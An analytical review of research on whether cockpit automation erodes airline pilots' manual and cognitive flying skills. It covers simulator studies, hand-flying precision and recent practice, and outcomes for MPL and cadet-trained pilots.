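Pilots almost always noticed that something was wrong, but they were worse at finding the cause and avoiding its effects. Twelve of them ignored the flight director and followed the faulty altimeter until they were more than 300 feet off their altitude. They trusted a basic instrument over the automation when the instrument was wrong, which is the reverse of automation dependency. These twelve included all five pilots who did not check another altimeter and seven of the 11 who did.

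The false airspeed readings presented a problem similar to the one on Air France 447. Fifteen of the 16 pilots followed them until the stick shaker went off. Fourteen lowered the nose at the first warning, which the Colgan and Air France pilots did not do, but only five added thrust. Half the pilots had no more than two stall warnings before they resolved the problem, while the rest had between four and 13.

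Since 15 pilots identified the failure at some point, many of them evidently took a long time to do so or did not know how to respond. The repeated stall warnings suggest many could not quickly set a known nose angle and thrust, which the Air France crew also failed to do.

The result looks worse than the one in the BEA's review of real events, in which all 13 crews stayed within their aircraft's safe range of speeds and angles. But the two pilots in each of those crews worked together, while the NASA participants had a colleague who would not help them diagnose the fault. In most of the real events, the fault also cleared by itself within minutes.

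Seven pilots said their airline's recurrent training at least sometimes included puzzling instrument readings, but they did no better than the others on any of the three failures. Casner and colleagues suggest that airlines may rehearse a few familiar failures, which would not prepare pilots for an unfamiliar one.

### Wandering minds

The pilots' answers to the experimenter suggest that automation might weaken cognitive flying skill by letting their minds wander. They said they were thinking about something unrelated to the flight 20% of the time when the automation was flying the aircraft, 11.7% when they flew by hand with the flight director, 6.9% when they flew by hand on raw data, and 5% when they navigated without the computer.

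Flight Safety Foundation describes a companion study, from the same simulator sessions, in which pilots' minds sometimes wandered during uneventful periods. Designers had intended cockpit automation to give pilots more time to plan ahead.

Pilots whose minds wandered more also made more navigation errors. The correlation was .56, and its square indicates that differences in mind-wandering could account for about 31% of the variation in errors. When pilots faced false airspeed readings, the correlation between mind-wandering over the whole session and the number of stall warnings was .76, or about 58% of the variation. Mind-wandering had no significant relationship with hand-flying errors.

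Casner and colleagues think that some pilots have stopped following the flight closely while the computer navigates, and that their navigation skills have faded as a result. If they are right, inattention and skill loss are not entirely separate problems, because years of inattention could erode skill. But the correlations have at least two other possible explanations. Some pilots may simply be less attentive, and so make more errors during the test whether or not they have lost any skill. Or pilots who were never good at navigating may stop paying attention because they find it harder to follow what the computer is doing.

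The lack of a correlation with hand-flying errors counts somewhat against the idea that some pilots were worse at everything. But the pilots made few serious hand-flying errors, which would have made a correlation harder to detect. The sample was also only 16 people, so a measured correlation of .56 is compatible with a true value from about .1 to .8, and one of .76 with a true value from about .4 to .9.

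Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots either practise the cognitive tasks more, possibly on computer-based simulators, or monitor the automation more actively. They doubt that the second is achievable, because people find it hard to keep their minds on a system that seldom fails. Older laboratory work offers some support for active monitoring. *Degradation of Learned Skills* (Gardlin and Sitterley, 1972), a review that Boeing prepared for NASA, summarises experiments in which people retained skills better if they rehearsed them mentally, although physical practice worked better still. Those experiments tested skills that combine perception and movement, so they do not show whether following the computer's navigation would preserve a pilot's own navigation skills.

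### Why the skills fade differently

The NASA researchers expected this pattern because of an experiment that Robert Mengelkoch, Jack Adams and Charles Gainer published in 1971. Its participants were 26 male undergraduates at the University of Illinois, according to Gardlin and Sitterley, although Casner and colleagues refer to them as pilots. They had four hours of classroom teaching and then either five or ten 50-minute sessions in a simple instrument-flying simulator. After a break of about four months, they flew the same mission again.

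For procedures, such as checklist steps and responses to emergencies, the researchers measured how much the students had forgotten as follows:

retention loss = 100 × (errors on first flight after the break − errors on last training flight) ÷ total possible errors

The loss was 16.5% for students with ten sessions and 20.1% for those with five. It was largest, at 20.9% and 28.2%, for procedures that did not have to be done while flying. The students retained their aircraft control skills better. Those with ten sessions got significantly worse only at holding airspeed, while those with five also got worse at holding altitude and bank. All regained their earlier level of control within two to four sessions.

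Part of the explanation may be that hand-flying supplies constant reminders. If the nose drops, the instruments show it at once and the pilot can correct it. But a pilot who forgets to set the next course gets no such reminder and may not notice the mistake until several miles later.

Gardlin and Sitterley argue that people forget procedures faster than continuous movements because the steps of a procedure are usually less organised in space and time, not because the two are fundamentally different kinds of task. In the experiments they review, people's performance at the end of training was the best predictor of their performance after a break. Airline pilots learn to control an aircraft very thoroughly, so on this account it is unsurprising that they retain the skill.

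The NASA pilots also got more practice at manual skills than at cognitive ones. They still made takeoffs and landings, and most did some extra flying by hand, but none navigated by radio beacons. Their results alone therefore can't show whether cognitive skills are inherently more fragile or just get less use. The Illinois experiment helps separate these explanations, because the students practised neither skill during the break and still lost more of the procedures than of the manual skill. But they had at most about eight hours in the simulator, so the size of their losses is a poor guide to how much veteran airline pilots would lose.

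Casner and colleagues draw the same lesson from the rules on how recently a pilot must have flown. A pilot can go almost two years without flying and still fly alone in visual conditions, but the limit for instrument flying, which is mentally harder, is six months.

### Decay or never-skilling?

The NASA experiment has important gaps even as a test of skill decay. It had only 16 participants, all volunteers. They had not taken the same test earlier in their careers, so we do not know whether their skills had declined, or by how much. The experiment also had no comparison group, such as pilots of similar age and experience who still flew older aircraft. A 747 pilot in 1980 might also have misjudged the missed approach point at an unfamiliar airport with an unhelpful colleague, though probably less often, since pilots then navigated this way routinely.

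The test doesn't measure how often crews would make these errors on real flights, where a second pilot should catch many of them and the alerting system that the researchers disabled normally works.

All 16 pilots said they had received considerable training in raw-data flying early on, so they do not represent a generation that learned on automation. The researchers warn that their findings depend on this initial mastery, and that training pilots differently in future, particularly with less emphasis on basic handling and instrument scanning, "may invalidate" them. The experiment therefore provides evidence about how skills decay, but almost none about never-skilling, the failure to acquire them in the first place.

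Hand-flying skill survived years of light use, which is reassuring, but the pilots tested had first learned it well. Pilots who learned less of it may not do as well. The results on cognitive skill are worrying for both groups. If pilots who once navigated by beacons now make these mistakes, newer pilots who have barely done it are unlikely to do better, although the NASA experiment did not test any.

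### Students who planned flights with a tablet

A later experiment controlled how much automation people used, which the NASA researchers could not do. In *Evaluation of Cognitive Skill Degradation in Flight Planning*, Volz and Dorneich (2020) had people calculate values such as heading, flight time and fuel either manually or with an automated aid. Volz's master's thesis at Iowa State University, *Cognitive skill degradation* (2018), gives detailed figures for what appears to be the same experiment.

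The participants were 59 students with no experience of flight planning. They learned to use an E6-B, a circular slide rule that pilots use for flight-planning calculations, and practised until they could complete a test without errors. They then did five trials two weeks apart, and 46 completed all five. One group always used the slide rule. Another alternated between the slide rule and a tablet that did the calculations. The third used the slide rule in the first and last trials and the tablet in the middle three.

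| Group | Correct in first trial | Correct in last trial | Minutes taken in last trial | Workload rating in last trial |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always manual | 73% | 50% | 6.8 | 2.6 |
| Alternating | 75% | 47% | 8.9 | 3.9 |
| Mostly tablet | 78% | 37% | 10 | 5.7 |

The students who had mostly used the tablet declined significantly more than those who had always worked manually. They also took longer and found the last trial more demanding. But the three groups' scores in the last trial did not differ significantly, so the evidence that the tablet made students less accurate is fairly weak. There is stronger evidence that it made manual work slower and harder for them.

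The always-manual group also got much worse, which lack of use can't explain. Most of its decline had happened by the second trial, and its score then stayed at about 50%. The researchers deliberately gave no feedback, so students could keep repeating the same mistakes. Regular practice may do little to preserve a new skill if nobody corrects the learner.

In some ways, these students are closer than the NASA pilots to people who enter an automated profession, because they learned the manual method only briefly before using a machine to do the work. But because they did learn it, their results show the decay of a weakly learned skill rather than never-skilling, in which people never learn the skill at all. With the tablet, they got at least 90% of answers right, which is a good reason to automate the task.

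Pilots Volz interviewed thought beginners should learn the calculations by hand before using an aid. They would use the computer for the exact figure but make a rough estimate themselves to catch obviously wrong answers. In their experience, beginners tended to accept whatever the tablet produced, even after typing in the wrong numbers.

### Pilots who had stopped flying

Honeywell ran a more realistic study of airline pilots, which the FAA paid for. In *Cognitive Skill Degradation*, Lubold, Finseth and colleagues (2024) tested 24 pilots on a simulated flight from Phoenix to Los Angeles, half in an Airbus A320 simulator and half in a Boeing 737 simulator. Eight pilots were current, eight had not flown an airliner for six to 12 months, and eight had not for 12 to 24 months. The researchers watched them work through seven scenarios and questioned them about their reasoning after each one.

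Knowledge of the automation itself was among the most easily lost. Pilots in the group that had been away longest were more likely to engage an automatic system in the wrong mode, and some could not remember how to select the mode they wanted. They remembered the general principles of flight and engines much better, as well as local details such as the terrain around Phoenix. Skill at gathering information, combining it and making estimates seemed to decline more than skill at planning or communicating.

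Managing the computers takes practice, just as hand-flying does, and a pilot returning after a long break may be poor at it. This complicates the picture of pilots who can manage the computers but have forgotten how to fly. It also strengthens the case for Vanderburgh's advice to switch to simpler automation when confused, provided the pilot's hand-flying has held up better. The Honeywell study concentrated on cognitive skills, so it can't confirm that hand-flying had held up better.

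Many weaknesses were not linked to time away from flying. Half of the 24 pilots had trouble programming and checking a holding pattern, in which an aircraft circles while it waits, and the current pilots were not noticeably better at it. Two pilots, one of them current, left the speedbrakes out after engine power had increased, much as the crew near Cali had. Lubold and colleagues suggest that some pilots may never have been fully proficient at these tasks. They also suggest that routine can erode knowledge. Some current pilots struggled to find information in flight paperwork with an unfamiliar layout, perhaps because they were used to reading their own airline's version without much thought.

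The differences between the groups are hard to interpret because the inactive pilots were older, and age could explain some of the forgetting. Among the 737 pilots, for example, the current pilots averaged 48 years old, and those who had been away longest averaged almost 65. The groups were also small, and much of the evidence came from how the researchers classified what pilots said and did.

The study also doesn't isolate the effect of automation, because these pilots had stopped flying airliners altogether. The usual worry is about pilots who fly constantly but let the autopilot do most of the work. The pilots' recall improved as they worked through the scenarios, which is consistent with skill decay, but some of them misjudged how well they had done. One pilot who had been away for more than a year admitted to having "the comfort and confidence but not the performance".

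## Hand-flying tests and recent practice

Airline pilots who have done more hand-flying in the past month tend to fly by hand more accurately, and recent practice seems to matter more than how long ago they trained. The evidence comes mainly from simulator tests at two European airlines. Both sets of tests measured hand-flying much more finely than NASA's 747 experiment did.

### Short-haul and long-haul pilots

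For *Flying the Needles*, Andreas Haslbeck and Hans-Juergen Hoermann tested 126 pilots from one airline. Its rostering department picked them at random rather than asking for volunteers, who may be better than average. Short-haul pilots flew an Airbus A320 simulator and long-haul pilots an A340 simulator. Each made an approach to Munich in a gusty wind, with cloud down to 270 feet. Eight minutes before touchdown the autopilot and flight director failed, and the pilots had to follow the radio beams to the runway on raw data.

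In a follow-up using the same flights, Haslbeck, Hoermann and Gontar (2018), in *Stirring the Pot*, describe the four groups:

| Group | Pilots | Average age | Flight hours | Years since flight school | Landings in past 30 days |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Short-haul first officers | 39 | 30 | 3,438 | 5.8 | 16.1 |
| Long-haul first officers | 28 | 36 | 7,204 | 12.2 | 2.4 |
| Short-haul captains | 30 | 43 | 11,276 | 18.1 | 16.6 |
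| Long-haul captains | 29 | 50 | 14,969 | 24.4 | 3.5 |

The short-haul captains had finished flight school about six years earlier than the long-haul first officers but had made seven times as many recent landings. This helps separate the effects of recent practice from those of time since training, which would be impossible if practice simply declined with age.

The researchers measured deviations from the beams in dots, the marks on the pilot's display. One dot on the vertical scale is about 0.4°, or roughly 65 feet when the aircraft is 500 feet above the runway. Averaging the vertical and sideways deviations and combining the follow-up's subgroups gives these scores:

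| Height above ground | Short-haul pilots | Long-haul pilots |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3,000 to 1,000 feet | 0.12 dots | 0.29 dots |
| 1,000 to 270 feet | 0.15 dots | 0.29 dots |
| 270 to 50 feet | 0.42 dots | 0.65 dots |

The best predictor of a pilot's accuracy was whether they flew short-haul or long-haul. Haslbeck and Hoermann concluded that recent practice was a significantly stronger predictor than years since flight school, total flight hours or hours on the aircraft type. Rank and age had only minor effects.

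Pilots' sidestick movements followed the same pattern. Instructors recommend correcting roll and pitch separately on these aircraft, and pilots who mostly did so stayed closer to the beams. Between 1,000 and 270 feet, short-haul first officers moved the stick in both directions at once 30% of the time and short-haul captains 28%, compared with 46% for long-haul first officers and 47% for long-haul captains. Captains handled the stick much like first officers who flew the same type of route, even though the captains had trained about 12 years earlier.

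In *A Flight Simulator Study to Evaluate Manual Flying Skills of Airline Pilots*, Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues tested the two extreme groups against the licensing standard, which allows a deviation of at most one dot. Seven of 27 long-haul captains exceeded that limit, compared with two of 30 short-haul first officers. With so few failures, chance alone would make the captains look that much worse about one time in 20. The average deviations are stronger evidence. The captains' largest deviation above the correct path averaged 0.80 dots, and the first officers' averaged 0.48.

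### When the pilots trained

Years since flight school did not predict accuracy better than the previous month's flying, as they should have if hand-flying depended mainly on when a pilot trained. The short-haul first officers, who had left flight school around 2006, flew more accurately than captains who had trained almost 20 years before them. If newer pilots had learned to fly less well, these first officers should have done worst.

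This is evidence against a large generational decline at this airline, but a smaller one could have gone undetected. All the tests took place in 2011 and 2013, so the pilots with the most years since flight school had also trained earliest. If older courses taught hand-flying better but the skill then faded with time, the two effects could offset each other, and years since flight school could seem unimportant even though both effects were real.

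All the pilots also worked for one company with its own training scheme and career path. If applicants in general had become worse at flying by hand, a demanding airline could still have hired the good ones, which would hide the decline. We can therefore infer little from the results about never-skilling at airlines with less thorough training.

Short-haul and long-haul pilots also flew different aircraft, which makes the link to recent practice less direct. Airbus designed the A320 and A340 to handle alike, but the A340 is more than four times as heavy and approaches at 154 knots instead of 137. Haslbeck and colleagues accept that they cannot fully separate the effects of practice and aircraft on stick movements. In the comparison of extreme groups, the first officers had also reportedly practised manual flying in their last two simulator sessions, while the captains had concentrated on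 operational decisions. Some of the gap between the groups may therefore reflect the airline's choice of simulator training.

Long-haul pilots may also have flown less precisely because they chose not to make constant small corrections. More of them than short-haul pilots did leave small errors alone, perhaps to save effort, but this explains only part of the difference. Among pilots who kept correcting, the average vertical deviation between 1,000 and 270 feet was still 0.31 dots for long-haul pilots and 0.17 for short-haul pilots.

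### An approach on one engine

An earlier British study avoids the problem of different aircraft because all 66 pilots tested flew Boeing 737s for a low-fare airline. Ebbatson reported it in a 2009 PhD thesis, *The Loss of Manual Flying Skills in Pilots of Highly Automated Airliners*, and the main results appeared in a journal in 2010. The pilots had between 500 and 17,900 hours of experience and had made between zero and ten extended manual approaches in the past month, with an average of three.

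The pilots flew an approach through cloud in a crosswind, with one engine shut down and no autopilot, flight director or autothrottle. They could not see the runway at the minimum height, so they had to climb away on the remaining engine. Thrust on only one side swings the nose, so the pilot has to keep it straight with the rudder.

Ebbatson measured how the pilots moved the controls as well as where the aircraft went. A large jet responds slowly, so two pilots can follow nearly the same path even if one works much harder. He split each pilot's control movements into slow and fast components and calculated the power in each, which grows with the size of the movements. In a preliminary test, students' control power fell by 60% to 80% during a training course, while the accuracy of their flight path changed little.

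An examiner rated the hand-flying of 22% of the airline pilots as tolerable but weak. They had all just passed their annual proficiency check in the same simulator, so passing evidently does not guarantee strong hand-flying. The ratings seem reliable, since a second examiner watched 16 of the flights and agreed on all but one.

Total flight hours, hours on the 737 and the route by which pilots had trained all predicted performance poorly. Ebbatson concluded that recent practice mattered more than long-term manual experience. Twelve of his measures were related to the number of recent manual approaches, and only six to career hours in less automated airliners.

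That comparison is unfair, however. The p-values in the thesis imply that Ebbatson used a looser test for recent practice, which counts only correlations in the expected direction. Under the stricter test he applied to career experience, only five of the 12 results remain significant. He also checked each kind of experience against about 70 measures, so chance alone could produce three or four significant results for each.

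The most credible result for recent practice is that pilots who had made more manual approaches held a steadier airspeed on the way down. The correlation between the number of approaches and the variation in speed was −.44. Speed control was also a weak point for NASA's pilots and the Illinois students.

But the strongest correlation in either set, −.51, was with career experience. Pilots who had spent more hours in less automated airliners used less rudder power during the climb on one engine, which suggests that they anticipated the swing instead of reacting to it. Pilots rarely get to practise this on ordinary flights, so recent flying may not make up for a lack of earlier experience. Pilots who have flown only automated airliners may therefore lack some of this skill, though one correlation in one study can't establish that. Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues also cite a 1995 experiment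 by Veillette, in which pilots accustomed to automation strayed significantly further from the intended path than those who were not.

Skill could also influence how much pilots practice in Ebbatson's study, because they partly choose how often to fly by hand, and those who are good at it may do it more. Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* reports that some pilots avoid manual flying for fear of triggering alerts in flight data monitoring, the routine analysis of recorded flights. Pilots with weaker skills have more reason to worry about such alerts. This objection applies less to the other airline's results, because the number of landings depends largely on whether a pilot flies short or long routes.

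The two studies partly offset each other's weaknesses. Ebbatson kept the aircraft the same but did not control for pilots' reasons for practising, while Haslbeck and Hoermann compared pilots whose routes largely determined their practice but who flew different aircraft. Neither study followed the same pilots over time, though Ebbatson proposed testing pilots repeatedly as they moved from older airliners to highly automated ones. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, cite both studies as observational evidence and note that such studies do not isolate the effect of a change in practice on later performance.

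### Confident pilots with low grades

Gillen, an airline captain, had 30 pilots at US airlines fly five manoeuvres in a simulator with no flight director, autothrottle, flight management computer or map. The manoeuvres were a takeoff, an engine failure during takeoff at the speed where it is too late to stop, a holding pattern, an instrument approach and a missed approach. An examiner graded each manoeuvre from 1 to 5. A 4 meant the pilot met the standard for an airline transport pilot certificate, a 3 meant minor deviations the pilot promptly corrected, and a 2 meant major deviations lasting more than ten seconds.

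The average grade was significantly below 4 on every manoeuvre. Takeoffs did best, at 3.2, and holding patterns worst, at less than 2.4.

Yet every pilot agreed at least somewhat that they could fly a takeoff with an engine failure, an approach and a missed approach on raw data, and 53% agreed strongly. Gillen concluded that they had a false sense of confidence, because their answers did not correlate with their grades. But all the pilots gave one of two answers to this question, so there was little variation for their grades to correlate with. If Gillen is right, airlines cannot rely on pilots to know when they need practice. However, 79% of his pilots agreed that their basic instrument skills had declined, and in Ebbatson's study 77% thought that flying a highly automated aircraft had made their manual flying worse.

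The pilots may also have overestimated how much useful practice they were getting. About 79% said they often practised basic instrument skills, and 80% strongly agreed that they usually hand-flew below 10,000 feet. The survey had no question about whether they also turned off the flight director, which few of NASA's pilots did for practice.

Gillen's finding of grades below the certification standard could reflect skill decay, incomplete learning or simply a harder test. The pilots flew the manoeuvres without a briefing, whereas candidates for a certificate prepare for the test. Nobody had graded the same pilots this way earlier in their careers, so the grades don't prove that their skills declined. Some may never have flown the manoeuvres very well on older equipment, because 46% had spent two years or less flying airliners without glass cockpits.

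Gillen also found no significant difference between pilots of large widebody jets, who make few landings, and pilots of smaller jets, who make many. This seems to contradict the finding at the European airline, but the comparison involved only 12 widebody pilots and 18 others, and a five-point scale can miss differences of a fraction of a dot. The widebody pilots also had more experience in older aircraft, which might have compensated for their lack of recent practice. If so, that would be another sign that early experience has lasting value, but in this study two effects that cancel out would look the same as no effect at all.

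### Large errors and small deviations

NASA's finding that pilots mostly keep their hand-flying skills is compatible with all this, because its researchers were looking for larger errors. A pilot can become much less precise without moving the deviation needle to the end of its scale, typically two dots from the centre, or straying more than 10 knots from the assigned speed.

For example, suppose that two pilots fly the same approach on raw data:

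| | Well-practised pilot | Rusty pilot |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average deviation from the beams | 0.15 dots | 0.30 dots |
| Largest deviation | 0.5 dots | 1.2 dots |
| Largest speed error | 4 knots | 9 knots |
| Errors by NASA's limits | 0 | 0 |
| Within the one-dot licensing limit? | Yes | No |

NASA's count would correctly show no difference between them. The European researchers would find, also correctly, that the rusty pilot was half as precise, and an examiner applying the one-dot limit would be right to fail that pilot.

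The choice of measure doesn't fully explain the difference between the two studies' results, because some of Gillen's grades were low enough to indicate large errors. The tasks also differed. NASA's pilots still had the programmed route during their hand-flying test, while Gillen's had no computer or map. To fly a holding pattern without these aids, a pilot must work out how to enter it, time each leg and allow for the wind. These are cognitive skills, so the low grades for holding fit NASA's finding that pilots have more trouble with such skills than with moving the controls.

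A loss of precision is harmless on most flights, since an aircraft 20 feet above the ideal path can still land normally. It is more dangerous when the pilot also has to correct an earlier mistake. Ebbatson describes an Airbus A321 whose crew chose to hand-fly the approach to East Midlands airport in England. They had not set the flight director to follow the approach, so it did not prompt them to descend and they were slightly too high. They turned it off and continued on raw data with plenty of distance left to recover. But the pilot could not hold the aircraft steady and let the speed fall too low, then had to raise the nose so far to slow the descent that the tail hit the runway.

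## Pilots trained on automated aircraft from the start

Some pilots now start flying airliners with fewer than 300 hours of training, most of it in simulators. If automation can keep people from acquiring a skill, these pilots should be among the first to lack it. They have mostly done about as well as other new pilots in training and on routine flights, and only somewhat worse in airline checks, but researchers have rarely tested them with the automation off. They also learned to fly a small aircraft by hand first, so they have not skipped manual learning altogether.

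### Short routes to an airliner

Airline cadet schemes take people with little or no flying experience and train them for a particular airline. The Asiana captain who misjudged his descent into San Francisco also started with no flying experience. Cadets traditionally earn an ordinary commercial licence. The international standard for that licence is 200 flight hours, or 150 on an approved course, nearly all in real aircraft. The Civil Aviation Authority of Singapore (2020) describes the usual progression from a small single-propeller aircraft to a larger one with several propellers, and then to the airliner.

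The Multi-crew Pilot Licence (MPL) departs further from conventional training. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency that sets aviation standards, created it in 2006, its first new licence in 50 years. Wikander and Dahlström, in *The Multi Crew Pilot Licence*, trace it to an industry consensus that conventional training, then almost 70 years old, had reached its limits. The licence qualifies pilots only as co-pilots in aircraft with at least two pilots, so students learn to work as part of a crew from early on. It requires at least 240 hours, but simulator time counts towards the total.

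Rosenkrans (2014), in *Bright Prospects*, describes ICAO's first review of the licence, which covered 15 courses and 586 trainees. They averaged about 286 hours, only about 85 of them in real aircraft. The hand-flying they did falls into three parts:

- In the first phase, students fly light aircraft such as Cessnas and Pipers, including some flights alone.
- They practise recovering from upsets, such as a stall or a steep bank. In 2014 this was the only ICAO licence course that required it, and many schools taught it in aerobatic aircraft.
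- They make 12 takeoffs and landings in the airliner itself. The trainees in ICAO's review needed about 14 on average, and one needed 36.

The course also includes visual and instrument flying, according to the UK Civil Aviation Authority's *Multi pilot licence for aeroplanes*. After ground school and communications training, cadets at Etihad Airways take a seven-hour course in basic hand-flying that teaches them to control the aircraft by its pitch, attitude and power. Crews need this knowledge when the airspeed readings fail, as they did on Air France 447.

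It is less clear how much raw-data flying these students do. Rosenkrans (2014), in *Timely Refinements*, reports that courses divided instrument training differently between raw data and automation, and that this needed further study. Two pilots with the same licence may therefore have had quite different amounts of raw-data training. One operator also wanted its regulator to reduce the manual part of the training by cutting the 12 landings, which it considered a waste of resources.

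### How MPL graduates have done

Every school but one in ICAO's review had a 100% pass rate, and the other had 98%. However, ICAO had not collected data on how many students dropped out before the final check. Airlines had also helped select the students on every course, and Lufthansa accepted only about 9% of applicants. Because the students were chosen so carefully, their high pass rates are weak evidence of how good the training was.

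The graduates' early airline flights are more informative. Instructors recorded about 21 cases of trouble with a manoeuvre, and fewer with managing workload. ICAO was surprised that some graduates also had difficulty monitoring the flight's progress in cruise. Others had trouble with precision approaches and normal landings. In the vast majority of these cases the instructor only needed to discuss the problem afterwards, and about 1% were failed manoeuvres. The graduates flew an average of 105 flights before they were fully qualified, though one needed 281.

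ICAO's review had no conventionally trained group for comparison, so we can't tell whether these weaknesses were unusual. New first officers of any kind have trouble with landings. Trouble with monitoring in cruise is more interesting because it involves cognitive flying skill, but it could equally reflect inexperience.

People who had worked with both groups were mostly positive about the MPL. Some captains had been nervous about flying with MPL graduates and then came to prefer them. A Transport Canada official, who admitted having seen very little of the MPL, thought it fundamentally better than the usual route. Dirk Kröger, who ran Lufthansa's pilot schools, said that students who completed their airline training did equally well whichever course they had taken, provided the conventional course was also based on demonstrated competence. Many of these speakers ran or promoted such courses,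 and their comments were impressions of training and ordinary flights, not results from raw-data tests.

The international pilots' federation wanted evidence from later in these pilots' careers, up to their promotion to captain, including data from routine flights. Balkan, Soran and colleagues (2026) now provide some of this evidence in *A Quantitative Analysis of the Impact of Traditional vs. MPL*. They used 15 months of flight data monitoring at one airline to compare 123 first officers who held an MPL with 251 who had trained conventionally, counting how often flights exceeded the airline's limits on 17 types of event and seven measures of manual flying. The MPL group had significantly fewer hard landings and fewer touchdowns too far down the runway. It also did better on stall warnings.

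This is the most direct evidence so far about MPL graduates' hand-flying, because pilots usually land by hand. It counts against the idea that simulator-based training leaves pilots unable to land an airliner well. About two dozen comparisons could produce one significant result by chance. The difference in long touchdowns (p < 0.001) is too strong to dismiss that way, but the hard-landing result (p = 0.008) is less secure.

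The groups may still have differed in ways unrelated to their courses, such as how the airline selected them or how long they had been flying. Captains also decide who makes the difficult landings, and a cautious one might keep those from a less experienced colleague. Most importantly, on routine flights the automation has normally brought the aircraft to the right place at the right speed before the pilot takes over. The data can show that MPL graduates handle the last few hundred feet well, but not whether they could fly the rest of the approach on raw data or work out why an instrument was wrong.

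### Cadets in airline checks

Australian researchers made a more detailed comparison, although none of their pilots held an MPL. The first of their two studies, *Flight hours and flight crew performance in commercial aviation* (Todd and Thomas, 2012), drew on observations of crews on 287 ordinary flights. First officers with fewer than 1,500 hours did no worse on technical measures than those with more, but kept the autopilot on until a significantly lower altitude.

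This matters for the generational argument because the pilots with the least hand-flying experience were also getting the least practice. They may have lacked confidence, or their captains may have told them to leave the autopilot on. Either way, the equal technical scores are less reassuring, since a pilot who hand-flies only the last part of an approach has fewer chances to make mistakes.

Todd and Thomas (2013), in *Pilot experience and performance in an airline environment*, then used records of simulator checks, which include emergencies, and checks on ordinary flights. They compared cadets with "direct entrants", who had flown elsewhere before joining. The cadets had joined with average experience of between 246 and 561 hours, depending on the airline, and the direct entrants with between 3,826 and 6,734. Examiners rated each pilot from 1 to 5, and a 4 or 5 meant that the pilot exceeded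 the standard. In the simulator, the two groups compared as follows:

| Airline | When tested | Cadets | Direct entrants | Measures on which significantly fewer cadets exceeded the standard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Around the time of joining | 78 | 395 | 7 of 17 |
| B | Five years after joining | 35 | 81 | 0 of 15 |
| C | Within five years of joining | 33 | 134 | 1 of 15 |

All the pilots eventually passed. At Airline A, 69% of cadets exceeded the standard when following radio beams to the runway, compared with 91% of direct entrants. For normal landings, the figures were 73% and 88%. These cadets were second officers, who relieve other pilots during cruise and do not land the aircraft, so they had little chance to catch up. The one simulator measure at Airline C was leadership, but its cadets also scored lower for landings on ordinary flights.

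Airline B's results are the most useful for separating inexperience from a lasting gap. After five years, its cadets had about 4,000 hours and the direct entrants about 11,000, yet no difference met the study's threshold for significance. The check included holding patterns, navigation by radio beacons and approaches without a beam for vertical guidance, which are similar to the tasks that pilots tested by NASA and by Gillen struggled with. If training as a cadet left a permanent gap in a pilot's skills, some sign of it should have appeared here. However, the cadets showed a slight tendency to score lower overall, and with only 35 of them the study could have missed a moderate difference.

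Low hours seemed to matter more than the way pilots had joined. When Todd and Thomas divided Airline B's first officers by flight time, only three of the 19 with fewer than 1,500 hours exceeded the standard for handling, compared with 69% of the rest. This gap may be partly because examiners seemed reluctant to give inexperienced pilots more than a 3. But four of the 19 also had to repeat a landing with an engine out, compared with five of the other 150, and the examiners' reluctance is a less convincing explanation for that. The more experienced group included 43 former cadets, however, so low-hour pilots apparently can improve.

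The published results do not separate manoeuvres flown with automation from those flown without it. An examiner might give a 4 to a pilot who lets the autopilot fly a holding pattern and the same grade to one who works it out unaided, although only the second has demonstrated cognitive flying skill.

### The US studies of new airline pilots

In the United States, the best evidence about low-hour pilots comes from before the 1,500-hour rule, when a typical new first officer had about 300 hours. The Pilot Source Studies, a series that began in 2010, compare new pilots' backgrounds with their progress through training at regional airlines. In the first, which covered about 2,200 pilots hired between 2005 and 2009, AOPA's *So you want to be an airline pilot?* reports these failure rates:

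| Flight hours when hired | Did not complete training |
| --- | --- |
| Fewer than 500 | 4.4% |
| 501 to 1,000 | 3.4% |
| More than 1,500 | 7.9% |

Pilots with very few hours completed the course more often than those with the most hours. But pilots who apply to a regional airline after many years elsewhere may be older, may have had their last formal training longer ago, or may have been turned down by other airlines.

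The pattern also varied between studies. Smith, Smith and colleagues (2020) report in *Pilot Source Study 2018* that pilots with 501 to 1,000 hours needed less extra training than other groups in the 2010 study but more in the 2012 study, which covered 4,024 pilots at seven other airlines. In the 2018 study of 9,776 pilots, total flight hours made no significant difference to whether pilots needed unusually long supervision on their first airline flights.

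The later studies can't test the effect of very low flight hours, because the law had removed pilots with so few hours from the sample. The group with the fewest flight hours in the 2018 results had 750 to 999. The law also makes new American pilots a weaker test of never-skilling, since most now spend hundreds of hours in small aircraft before joining an airline.

All four studies measured whether pilots finished their training and how much extra they needed. In 2018, none of the airlines had recorded graded scores. About 95% of the pilots with records did not have to repeat the manoeuvres test, the part most likely to include hand-flying, so the measure could identify only the weakest pilots and could not distinguish those who barely passed from those who flew very well on raw data.

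### From glass displays to dials

Another way to look for never-skilling is to give conventional instruments to students who have only used glass displays. A glass display puts attitude, speed, altitude and often a map on one or two screens, whereas a conventional panel spreads the information over separate dials that the pilot must scan and combine.

Whitehurst and Rantz (2011), in *Transitioning from Digital to Analog Instrumentation*, describe a survey of flight instructors at one college. The instructors reported that 95% of students who had trained in glass cockpits had trouble keeping track of their situation when they switched to dials. For 34% the trouble was only initial, but 7% were still struggling at the end of that phase of training. The other 5% had no trouble, and all of them had used dials before.

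Whitehurst and Rantz then ran an experiment with six students at Western Michigan University who had completed instrument training. All six flew four simulated flights in a Cessna 182 with a glass display. Three then flew four more with dials, while the other three kept the glass display. The researchers counted how often each student strayed outside the limits for an instrument flight test. The group that switched did worse in cruise (p = 0.037) and on the approach (p = 0.002).

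Those p-values are too low because the analysis treated the 24 flights after the switch as independent, when they came from only six people. One weak student could have affected four of them. Whitehurst and Rantz called their work a pilot study and asked for a larger sample.

Other comparisons suggest that any effect is temporary or small. Beginners trained in a simulated Cessna 172 with one type of display and then flew a search mission. The type they had trained on made no significant difference to how well they flew. At one flight school, students in glass-cockpit aircraft repeated more lessons before their first solo flight than students with dials, but fewer later. The two groups followed different syllabuses, so the display may not have been the cause. Airline pilots who moved back from glass cockpits to older airliners told interviewers they adapted after a few days of retraining,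 although they missed the map.

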